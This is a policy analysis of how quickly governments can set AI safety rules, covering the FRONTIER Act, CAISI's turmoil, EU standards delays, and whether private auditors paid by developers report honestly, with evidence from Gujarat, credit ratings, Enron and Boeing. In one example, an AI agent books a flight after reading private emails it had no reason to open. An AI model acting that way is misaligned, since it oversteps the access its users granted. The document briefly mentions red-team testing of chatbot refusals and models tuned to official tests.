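The committee got that far partly by putting off the hardest questions. One of the bills would give CAISI a permanent legal basis, and Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that members approved it unanimously on June 25. The June draft had included $100 million a year for the centre, but the bill included $20 million. Obernolte called that insufficient and proposed an amendment to restore the larger amount, then withdrew it. He also withdrew an amendment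 to lift a cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire. The committee's chairman promised to settle the funding later.

In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December floor vote on a combined bill. Coverage in late November describes a rewrite but no hearing. By then, Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan was reworking the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also extend audits to recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over much of the work of developing its own successors.

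Obernolte said that House Republicans still hoped to pass the summer's AI legislation before the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Unfinished bills lapse on that date.

#### What Congress disagrees about

Audits are less of an obstacle to federal AI legislation than the recurring argument over whether it should override state laws. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told the same September conference that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and third-party auditing. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) traces the argument over state laws back to July 1, 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered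 the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

Between the June draft and the July bill, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act changed which state laws it would override. Trahan's November 19 outline would change this again, to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, but it still had no bill text by November 29. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, would reject a federal standard that stopped states from going further, and he is drafting his own auditing bill.

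Congress can act faster when members agree. On September 16 the House voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, 90 days after its introduction. The bill would make state regulators consider charging data centres for the full cost of their power supply, according to Financial Express' *Trump’s ‘next oil’ boom targeted in new US bill* (2026). Although that is a modest demand, the bill stalled in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) reports that the vote was 57 to 43, short of the 60 votes most bills need to end debate.

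Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats in January, so they will need some Republican votes to pass a safety law and many more to override a veto. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes a president who has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry, and Republican majorities that spent two years mostly supporting innovation. Some of the delay was therefore a choice, so the pacing problem doesn't explain all of it.

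A single committee for AI might shorten a bill's route through the House. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against creating one to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite.

At a conference panel on December 1, neither Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, nor Alan Butler of EPIC expected a comprehensive law within a year. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, expected some federal action but doubted that it would be comprehensive (Keith (2026) covers the panel in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Nat Purser, who directs US policy at AVERI, told the Associated Press that she was more optimistic than a year earlier because the public now cares more and states are passing their own laws.

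### How long a federal rule takes

When Congress does pass a law, it usually leaves the details to an agency, which studies the problem and drafts a rule. A White House office reviews the most important drafts, which can take 90 days. The agency then publishes its proposal, collects comments, often for 60 days, and must answer the significant ones before it issues a final rule. Opponents can then sue. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in June 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. A phrase like the FRONTIER Act's "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" would leave opponents a lot to dispute in court.

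The Federal Trade Commission took five years to issue its "click-to-cancel" rule, which would have required companies to make subscriptions as easy to cancel as to start. The commission asked for public comment in October 2019 and proposed the rule in March 2023. It received more than 16,000 comments, held a hearing in January 2024 and issued the final rule that October.

Companies and trade groups sued, and a federal appeals court struck the rule down on procedural grounds on July 8, 2025, six days before most of it would have applied. The court found that the commission had skipped a preliminary analysis of costs and alternatives, which it must do when a rule will affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. The commission had worked on the rule for almost six years. Its procedure is stricter than most agencies', so this example is near the slow end of the range.

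In 2009, the Government Accountability Office reviewed 16 rules and found that they took about four years on average to complete. The fastest took about a year and the slowest nearly 14. In 2012, it found that workplace safety and health standards issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average. These may be a closer comparison for AI safety standards because many of them set technical limits on a hazard.

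*Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, used a much larger sample than the accountability office did and found little evidence that procedural requirements had seriously slowed federal rulemaking in general. Both findings can be right, because most federal rules are routine and the accountability office concentrated on significant ones. A rule on licensing AI verifiers would affect a few very rich companies with good lawyers, so it would probably take about as long as the significant rules. The FRONTIER Act would allow 180 days for that rule, about an eighth of the four-year average.

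Agencies can act much faster when Congress has exempted them from the usual rulemaking steps, as it has for most export controls. On October 29, 2026, the New York Times reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a close relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. On November 16, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal.

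The same kind of power let officials stop Fable 5 within hours in June. The government can use it to control who gets a product, but it is poorly suited to writing safety tests because officials don't have to publish a proposal that outside experts could correct.

### CAISI's leaders, staff and budget

In the United States, CAISI is largely responsible for writing tests and standards, but Congress has never formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. An administration can therefore reshape it at will. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025, and by November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

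In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI. The White House pushed him out after four days, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials acted once they realised he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon. His replacement, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. A Commerce official said everyone had understood from the start that Fall's appointment was interim, according to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. The director of NIST has run the centre since then, alongside his main job.

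Burns's removal matters beyond the few months of disruption. Hatheway observes that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them. If the White House treats a past job at one of those companies as disqualifying, it rules out many of the best candidates. These recruits do have a conflict of interest, but agencies in other fields handle such conflicts with disclosure and rules on which decisions a new recruit may take part in.

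Accounts differ on how much work CAISI's staff could do in the spring. Ball mentions a stop-work order in Hyperdimensional, under which they reportedly could not even communicate with other agencies. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, published by Hindustan Times in June, reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models, but that its staff were still evaluating models and coordinating with other agencies. The two accounts may describe different weeks. Officials also told CAISI to take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

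In November the centre still had no permanent director and was not publishing its research. Its officials had recently begun reporting informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Critics fear that politicians could alter or suppress its findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more money.

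CAISI could certainly use more than the $10 million a year it gets, which is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If each employee costs $200,000 a year in pay and overheads, $10 million would cover 50 people and leave nothing for computing. At that rate, the 100 to 1,000 testers implied by Stein and colleagues' figures would cost $20 million to $200 million a year. The $100 million in the June draft falls within that range, and the $20 million in the committee's bill is at the bottom of it.

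### Why Europe's standards came late

European legislators passed the AI Act before its standards were ready. The Act states many of its requirements in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Harmonised standards are supposed to turn these into requirements an engineer can check. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 30, 2025.

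Standards bodies work by consensus. Under the international definition, this means general agreement with no sustained opposition on important issues from any major group concerned. Nobody has a veto, but a determined group can prolong a committee's discussions for a long time. At ISO, experts from national standards bodies write a draft, and those bodies then have 12 weeks to comment and vote. The final draft usually goes to a second vote, which lasts eight weeks. It passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. ISO says the whole process usually takes about three years.

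CEN and CENELEC follow similar steps, though larger countries' votes count for more. Under the AI Act, the Commission must then assess the finished standard and list it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the Act only after it is listed.

Drafting started more than a year before the Act became final, so the experts were working towards a text that politicians were still changing. They also couldn't simply copy existing standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which helps a company manage risks to its own objectives, because the AI Act addresses risks to other people's health, safety and rights. Most of the experts are volunteers whose employers pay for their time, which limits how fast the work can go and gives large companies an advantage over charities and trade unions.

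By the spring of 2025, work on the standards was expected to run into 2026. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC asked small groups of experts to finish the most delayed drafts and allowed standards to be published after a successful first vote, without a final one. They hoped to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. Skipping the final vote saves months, but it gives people outside the small groups one less chance to object.

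The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, the amendment that postponed the high-risk rules, on November 19, 2025. Under the proposal, those rules would have started once standards and guidance were available, with a latest possible date for each set of rules. The final law instead sets fixed dates of December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the duties for listed uses would have begun.

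The European Union took about eight months to postpone its rules. By then, its experts had been working on the standards for more than three years. European politicians had agreed on the law, and, unlike in Washington, the delay came from the technical work they had handed to someone else.

### When there is no reliable test to prescribe

Some delay would remain even with a willing legislature, a well-funded agency and an efficient committee. A standard has to include a way to tell whether a product meets it, and for many AI risks nobody has a reliable way to do that yet.

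A working test makes it possible to set safety standards for cars. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls with dummies inside and measures what happens to the dummies. Researchers analyse and publish the results, and the agency sets national standards. This works because two laboratories that crash the same model of car in the same way should get similar readings, and because engineers can use the readings to learn something about injuries to real people.

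Suppose one laboratory sends Osterley's chatbot the 500 hostile requests about biological weapons and counts one useful answer. A second laboratory spends longer looking for ways around the refusals and counts 30. A regulator who wrote "no more than two useful answers" into law would have to specify how hard and how long the tester must try, and with what tools. The regulator would also need evidence that a low count means an attacker would get little help. Without it, the chatbot could pass the test and still be dangerous.

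AI agents also make standards harder to set. Sayash Kapoor, an incoming assistant professor at the University of California, Berkeley, says that older methods of testing agents checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked a flight. These methods could miss mistakes along the way, according to HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*. For example, an agent might book the right flight after reading private emails it had no reason to open.

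An outcome-based standard doesn't remove this problem, because someone still has to choose a test. Schruers said similarly at the December panel that lawmakers first need to define what an audit would measure and what standard it would use, and he suggested turning to bodies such as ISO. ISO could help with documenting what a company has done, but its committees don't have working tests for biological weapons.

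Governments can set numerical standards without long experience of how they affect quality and safety, as China did with its limits on how often a chatbot must refuse test questions. Companies may then tune their models to the official questions, and officials may grow attached to the measure even after it no longer means much.

Better tests come from research, which is slow partly for the reasons already given. When CAISI stops publishing its assessments, for example, outside researchers can't learn from its mistakes or repeat its work, so there is less research to base the next standard on.

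### One European timetable beside the models

The table shows the European standards for high-risk systems alongside some of the best-known models released in the same period. Each row lists models released since the row above.

| Date | European standards and rules | Some models released since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards | GPT-4 is two months old |
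| August 1, 2024 | AI Act enters into force | Claude 2, Gemini 1.0, Claude 3, GPT-4o |
| April 30, 2025 | Original deadline for the standards | OpenAI's o1 and o3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC shorten their procedure | Claude 4, GPT-5 |
| July 27, 2026 | Digital Omnibus postpones the high-risk duties | Gemini 3, Fable 5, GPT-5.6, Kimi K3 |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties begin for hiring tools and other listed uses | Not yet known |

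The first high-risk duties begin about four and a half years after the Commission's request. If a leading lab released a model every two months, the average that Kalkar and colleagues cite, it would release about 27 in that time. The real number will probably be lower because releases were less frequent in 2023, but the experts who started work when GPT-4 was new will still have seen several generations of models by the time the duties begin.

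How much the delay matters depends on what the standard says. Ball wrote in June 2026 that a safety standard the administration produced the next day might well be irrelevant by September. That seems right for a list of test questions or a description of the best available safeguards. It is less true of a rule that a company must keep records, check its training data for bias or let a human overrule the system. An employer can follow those rules whichever model its hiring software uses, so a standard for them could still be useful if it took effect four years after it was written.

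## Whether government slowness is a reason to rely on private auditors

Delays of four years or more are one of the main reasons people give for leaving the checking of AI systems to private auditors. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI changes faster than governments can write rules for it.
2. A rule tied to one state of the technology soon becomes useless or harmful.
3. Private auditors can update their methods faster than governments can update their rules.
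4. Light public oversight is enough to keep private auditors honest.
5. Therefore private auditors should do the checking.

Fathom argues most openly that government slowness is a reason to rely on private auditors. Its *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* says that "direct government regulation simply cannot keep up with the pace of innovation" and might suffocate it, and presents the EU AI Act as a warning. Fathom's proposals are more moderate, since it wants government to set the safety outcome and verification to be compulsory where the risk is catastrophic. Brundage and colleagues agree with Fathom about speed, but they oppose light oversight and want a strong public body to inspect the auditors.

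Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't quite follow, because the delays come from writing binding rules and the conclusion is about who tests systems. An agency needs a long procedure to change a regulation, but its testers could send Osterley's chatbot new requests tomorrow. Slow rulemaking is therefore a better argument against detailed rules than against government testing.

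### Governments that moved quickly

Some of the delay in Washington was a political choice, and governments have acted within months when they wanted to. Britain did so without passing a new AI law. In June 2023 its department responsible for AI had one AI researcher. Less than a year later, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), the institute's chair had built a team of more than 30 technical researchers, which had tested a frontier model before release and published its testing software for anyone to use.

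The institute did not set a pass mark, however. In February 2024, under its old name, the UK AI Safety Institute, it wrote in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* that the field had "virtually no established standards of best practice". It did not aim to call any system safe, and it took no responsibility for developers' release decisions. If it had found Osterley's nine useful answers, it could have told Osterley, but it had no official limit to compare them with.

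American officials were even faster in June 2026, when they reportedly gave Anthropic as little as ninety minutes to cut off foreign users of Fable 5 (Atlantic Council, *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, 2026). They also finished their voluntary testing framework by its August 1 deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The criteria may be good, but a company outside the scheme could not plan around them.

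California's governor, Gavin Newsom, brought forward the deadlines in the state's new audit laws. The criteria due in May 2027 will define who qualifies as a verifier, not how safe a model must be. At the start of December, Newsom was planning another order to prepare agencies for AI safety laws before the legislature passes them, according to *Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026). The order could save months, although the next governor could cancel it.

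None of the three governments had published a limit that a developer could design a model to meet. The US federal government kept its criteria secret, and California dealt with the auditors first. Britain lacked established tests, which is the most awkward of the three reasons for supporters of private auditing, because a private firm in 2024 would have lacked them too.

### How quickly rules go out of date

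The British institute's early work also shows how fast a technical rule could go out of date. Its researchers tested language models from 2021 to 2023 on 101 microbiology questions, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%. If a regulator in 2021 had required extra security for any model that answered half of them correctly, the rule would have covered no models at first and the leading models two years later, whether or not they could help anyone make a weapon.

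The National Law Review argues that a regulation prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete, but that a duty to have effective controls and independent tests should last considerably longer. So the second premise holds for technical details but mostly fails for general duties.

The developers' proposals differ on which part of the standards government should write. According to Fathom's comparison, Anthropic's framework and the June draft of the Great American AI Act would both have CAISI set the safety outcome, while OpenAI would have it set only the method of auditing. Fathom prefers that CAISI set the outcome, because somebody has to decide what "safe enough" means. That choice also suits a slow government, because methods change faster than outcomes and OpenAI's version would give government the part that is harder to keep current.

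An outcome-based standard can last for decades and still be hard to enforce. The FRONTIER Act's "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" would apply equally well to a model built in 2036. But to punish Osterley for failing to reach such a level, the government would have to convince a court that nine useful answers in 500 made the risk unacceptable, and Osterley would hire experts to testify that the chatbot's benefits outweighed the risk. A fixed limit of two useful answers would settle the case quickly, but it would also tempt Osterley to tune the chatbot to the official test requests.

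Brundage and colleagues warn that rigid criteria turn audits into box-ticking, while loose ones let companies shop for a lenient opinion and auditors cut corners. They suggest setting lasting goals and letting the practices for meeting them change, as in American financial auditing, where a general standard sets out what an auditor must achieve.

Even with a private auditor, someone has to turn a vague word like "acceptable" into a specific number of requests and a limit, and under the FRONTIER Act that would usually be the verifier. The easiest duties to enforce in court would be the procedural ones, such as retaining a verifier and answering its report within 14 days.

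### How quickly private auditors adapt

A single auditor can change a test faster than a legislature can change a law. METR reported on the abilities of AI agents in 2023, well before most companies were selling agents. The AI Evaluator Forum was founded in December 2025 and had its first standard, AEF-1, by January 2026. But AEF-1 governs the relationship between evaluators and companies, which is easier to agree on than a test for biological weapons risks.

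Government testers have not obviously been slower than private ones. The British institute showed some of METR's work on agents at the November 2023 summit, and by February 2024 it listed agent tests, including tests of models that use web browsers, among its own methods. METR and the institute could both move quickly because neither had to write a binding rule.

Private bodies that write common rules are often slow. ISO takes about three years to produce a standard. Hadfield and Clark observe that almost all government efforts to regulate AI have turned to outside organisations for technical standards. In the EU, these were CEN and CENELEC, private associations whose late drafts held up the high-risk rules, so Europe's delay is a poor argument against relying on government.

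Fathom could answer that competing auditors would not need a committee's consent. That is true, but much of their speed would come from skipping the agreement that makes results comparable. If one verifier sends Osterley 500 requests in English and another spends a month attacking the filter, a customer can't tell which of two certified chatbots is safer.

Good measurements of how fast private audit methods have changed are hard to find. The closest substitute is a survey by Brundage and colleagues of practice as of December 2025, which found that most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access, that assessments were one-off, and that companies often updated their systems without letting outsiders reassess them. Brundage and colleagues want more auditing, so they have some reason to stress the shortcomings. Still, their account suggests that a lack of access held auditors back at least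 as much as a lack of ideas.

An audit at their second level of assurance also takes months, so a developer that releases a model every two months might have replaced the audited one before the report came out. They propose reviewing slow-changing matters, such as who can stop a release, once or twice a year, and monitoring fast-changing ones automatically. Aviation has a similar rule, under which organisations must apply for an amended approval if changes mean that they no longer meet the requirements. For AI, nobody has agreed how large a change should trigger a new audit.

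Relying on private auditors also depends on having enough people who can do the work. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), Hadfield writes that the best independent work comes from a few small outfits, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, compares the FRONTIER Act's verifiers to bridge inspectors. If only three firms qualified and each appointment took nine months, the shortage would have the same effect as a ban. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office report on such shortages every year, but the reports would not train any evaluators.

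Hadfield has a better argument for private verifiers than speed. Asked why government shouldn't simply fund CAISI to run the tests, Hadfield replies that "the tests don't exist yet", and that researchers can't say when they have tested a model enough to call it safe. Hadfield argues that a licensed market would draw investment and talent into that science, which could be true even if governments were quick. But the market would need time to grow. The first compulsory report from a verifier under the FRONTIER Act might come two years after enactment, about twice as long as the British institute took to hire its first 30 researchers.

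### Whether light oversight would be enough

Whether the fourth premise holds depends mainly on who pays the auditor and how much it is allowed to see. An auditor that relies on Osterley for both its fee and its access has reasons to be lenient, even if its methods are modern.

The premise is also hard to reconcile with the claim that government can't keep up. Officials who don't understand the latest models will struggle to notice that an auditor has passed a dangerous one. Brundage and colleagues' idea of having a second team repeat an audit would partly solve this problem, because officials can act on a disagreement between two teams without having designed either test. But someone has to pay the second team and compel Osterley to let it in, which goes beyond light oversight.

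Even Fathom accepts that a competitive marketplace suits voluntary checks better than compulsory ones. For everyday harms, it wants companies to opt in for the sake of customers, insurance and legal clarity. It would make checks compulsory for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, where it doubts competition most.

### Designs that help public rules keep up

Legislators can limit a statute to the parts of a policy that change slowly. For Osterley, the law could fix who must be checked, what the checker may see and what outcome the company must reach. CAISI or a licensed verifier could then write the 500 requests and replace them every few months. This approach works with public or private testers, so it doesn't settle who should do the testing.

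#### Borrowing outside standards

A law can also adopt an existing standard. This saves years at the start, but the adopted text may later go without updates. When Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in 1970, it gave the new workplace safety agency, OSHA, two years to adopt existing standards without the usual procedure. In 1971 OSHA set limits on workers' exposure to several hundred chemicals, taking most of the limits from a list that a professional association had published in 1968.

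The association kept revising its list, but the legal limits did not change with it. In 1989 OSHA tried to tighten 212 limits and add 164 new ones in a single rule. A federal appeals court threw out the rule in 1992, largely because OSHA had not justified each limit separately. Most of the 1971 limits still apply, and OSHA itself considers many of them outdated.

Regulation of American mammography clinics went better. In 1992 Congress required every clinic to get a certificate by October 1994. It later let the Food and Drug Administration issue interim rules through a shorter process, and the agency borrowed heavily from standards that radiologists and others already used. Approved accreditation bodies, some private and some run by states, reviewed each clinic's images, and government inspectors visited every year. Clinics worked under the interim rules for three years before the final ones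 appeared in 1997. That year Congress's auditors reported that the law had improved mammogram quality.

The mammography rules worked partly because Congress expected the first version to be replaced and gave the agency a way to do it. OSHA could adopt its first standards quickly, but its process for updating them was slow. Mammography also had a reliable test, since an inspector could X-ray a plastic block with imitation tumours inside and count how many showed up. There is no comparably reliable test for whether an AI system could help someone make biological weapons. Interim rules for AI could start with things people already know how to check, such as whether the auditor tested the version on sale and what access the company refused.

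California's AB 1405 borrows existing standards more loosely. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), auditors must file a procedure that refers to applicable standards, including those from ISO and NIST. They have 90 days to report any change that makes their published information materially inaccurate or incomplete. An auditor could therefore adopt a better standard without waiting for the legislature to amend the law. The weakness is that one auditor may choose a stricter standard than another.

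#### Licences, stages and expiry dates

Revocable licences make verifiers responsible for staying current. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of a verifier whose methods become obsolete, so a verifier that kept testing with last year's requests would risk losing its business. How well this works depends on how well officials judge which methods are obsolete.

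A law could phase in its requirements, starting with the easier ones. It could require safety frameworks and incident reports at once, factual audits a year later, and limits on dangerous capabilities once laboratories can measure them consistently. Legislators would still need to set a final date for each stage, because otherwise a developer could benefit from prolonging the argument about whether the tests were ready.

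Expiry dates make legislators reconsider a rule. Saxena reports that the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on how companies build models, but only for three years unless Congress renewed the override. The Atlantic Council article proposes that emergency orders against a widely used model expire after 30 days unless the government presents new evidence, and that officials send Congress a written finding within 48 hours. The finding would have given Anthropic something to contest during the 19 days that Fable 5 was offline. The 30-day limit would not have taken effect by then, but it would have stopped the order from continuing indefinitely without new evidence.

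Automatic expiry is riskier for a rule that protects the public. From 2007 the United States required high-risk chemical plants to meet security standards but let the plants choose how to meet them. Congress let the programme's authority lapse in July 2023, after a senator blocked an extension that the House had passed almost unanimously, and federal inspectors could no longer make the plants comply. Automatic expiry suits an emergency power over a company like Anthropic, because the government then has to justify keeping it. It is safer to give an audit requirement a fixed review date and keep it in force until Congress replaces it.

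## Who pays the auditor, who chooses it, and what that does to findings

Light public oversight can't achieve much if auditors have strong reasons to report good news. In most audit markets, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. This arrangement is called "issuer-pays", after the companies that issue bonds and pay agencies to rate them. New York City's audits of hiring tools, the annual audits in Illinois and the White House Accord all let the company choose. An auditor who reports bad news may lose the client, and an invented numerical example shows when that risk outweighs the risk of getting caught hiding bad news.

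### An invented example

Osterley pays an audit firm $1 million a year. The firm has found nine useful answers, and the limit is two. It expects Osterley to hire someone else next year if it reports a fail. If it reports a pass, it estimates a 5% chance that the truth will come out, in which case fines and lost business would cost it $10 million.

The firm loses a $1 million fee if it reports a fail. A false pass has a 5% chance of being discovered and a $10 million penalty, so it costs the firm $500,000 on average, half as much as reporting the fail. The firm does better financially by lying whenever the fee at risk is larger than the chance of discovery multiplied by the penalty. At this fee, honesty is more profitable only if the penalty is above $20 million or the chance of discovery is above 10%, with the other unchanged.

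Now suppose a public body assigns the auditor and pays it the same $1 million whatever it reports. Reporting a fail costs the auditor nothing, while a false pass still costs it $500,000 on average. The auditor is therefore better off reporting honestly, although the penalty and the chance of discovery haven't changed.

An assigned auditor might still be lazy. If proper testing costs $600,000 and the expected penalty for skipping it is $500,000, the firm would come out $100,000 ahead by reporting a pass without testing. To prevent this, the public body could have a competent second team repeat one audit in five. That would raise the chance of discovery to at least 20% and the expected penalty to at least $2 million.

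Real auditors are less calculating, and most would refuse to sign a report they knew was false. The pressure probably affects their judgment of doubtful cases more often. If two answers are clearly useful and a third is borderline, an auditor who wants to keep Osterley's business can count the third as harmless without lying.

### The Gujarat pollution experiment

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's environmental regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

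Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to hire a certified auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the plant's smoke and waste water, and reported to the plant and the regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. The regulator also punished plants by cutting off their utilities, which it had done to about a tenth of those in the study during the previous year.

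The regulator, the auditors and the plants agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 to hire their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

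- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

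Towards the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to some of the plants that still hired their own auditors. The researchers could then compare reported pollution with independent measurements in both groups.

| Measure | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings for particulates (smoke and dust) that auditors placed just under the limit, at 75–100% of it | 73% | 39% |
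| Readings that the colleges found in that range | 19% | 14% |
| How far auditors overstated the share of all readings within the limits | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Average under-reporting of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

At plants that hired their own auditors, the auditors reported particulate levels over the limit in 7% of readings, while the colleges found them in 59%. The auditors had mostly made up numbers that were low enough to pass but not so low that they looked suspicious.

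Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them. Most of the improvement therefore came from the new system, not from better auditors. This is encouraging for AI, where good evaluators are scarce.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than that of the comparison group. Duflo and colleagues later reported the reduction as 28% and noted that Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The average reduction also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in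 the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect fell by almost half, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The experiment changed four things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers had not randomised that step. They argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, a central fund would not stop them from looking for a lenient one.

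The Gujarat study's lesson about incentives should apply to AI better than its method of checking auditors' work. Two laboratories that sample the same chimney should get similar readings, but two honest teams attacking the same chatbot may get different results. Linking auditors' pay to agreement with a second team could therefore penalize the more thorough auditor. The study also included 34 to 42 audit firms and hundreds of plants, while frontier AI has only a few auditors and developers.

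### Failures in other industries

#### Credit ratings

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that support Scholl's account of banks shopping for lenient credit ratings before the 2008 crash. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that, within one agency, the team monitoring existing ratings judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team responsible for winning business. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. The agency's published ratings were therefore less accurate than the judgments of some of its own staff. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency charged the companies and the other charged investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

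Government contributed to the failure. Regulators had built ratings into their rules, such as those on how much capital banks must hold, which gave the agencies a guaranteed market. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had no explicit power to supervise the agencies until 2006. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement that made banks pay for ratings up front. An agency then lost less by giving a poor grade, but the bank could still go to a different agency next time.

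#### Enron and the PCAOB

Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron in 2000 and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Challenging Enron's accounts would have put both fees at risk. After Enron collapsed in December 2001, Andersen's clients left and the firm broke up. Fear of such a collapse should in principle keep auditors honest, but Scholl points out that governments have since deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms, because too few would remain. The market for frontier AI auditors is much smaller, so officials might hesitate to close even a bad auditor.

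Before Enron collapsed, American accounting firms largely reviewed one another's work, with little government supervision. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the PCAOB to inspect them. It also barred auditors from selling many other services to audit clients and gave independent directors, instead of managers, the job of hiring the auditor. Three former SEC chairmen recommended requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not do so, and companies still choose and pay their auditors.

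Inspection is less effective if an auditor knows which files the inspectors will open, because it can improve those and neglect the rest. KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, hired people from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

#### Boeing

The US Federal Aviation Administration lets approved employees of aircraft manufacturers check designs on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees depended on the company for their salaries and promotions. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software that relied on a single sensor pushed their noses down.

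Investigators for a US House committee concluded that Boeing had withheld important information and that the FAA had delegated too much. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of responding employees who did this delegated work had perceived potential undue pressure. FAA managers had also overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected. Public inspectors would therefore not have been enough without their managers' support. In 2020 Congress ordered the FAA to approve each of these company employees individually and banned interference with their work.

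#### Breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone not approved for medical use. Hundreds of thousands of women received its implants. PIP paid a German firm, TÜV Rheinland, to act as its notified body, and TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never tested an implant or examined the company's business records. French public inspectors found the silicone in March 2010.

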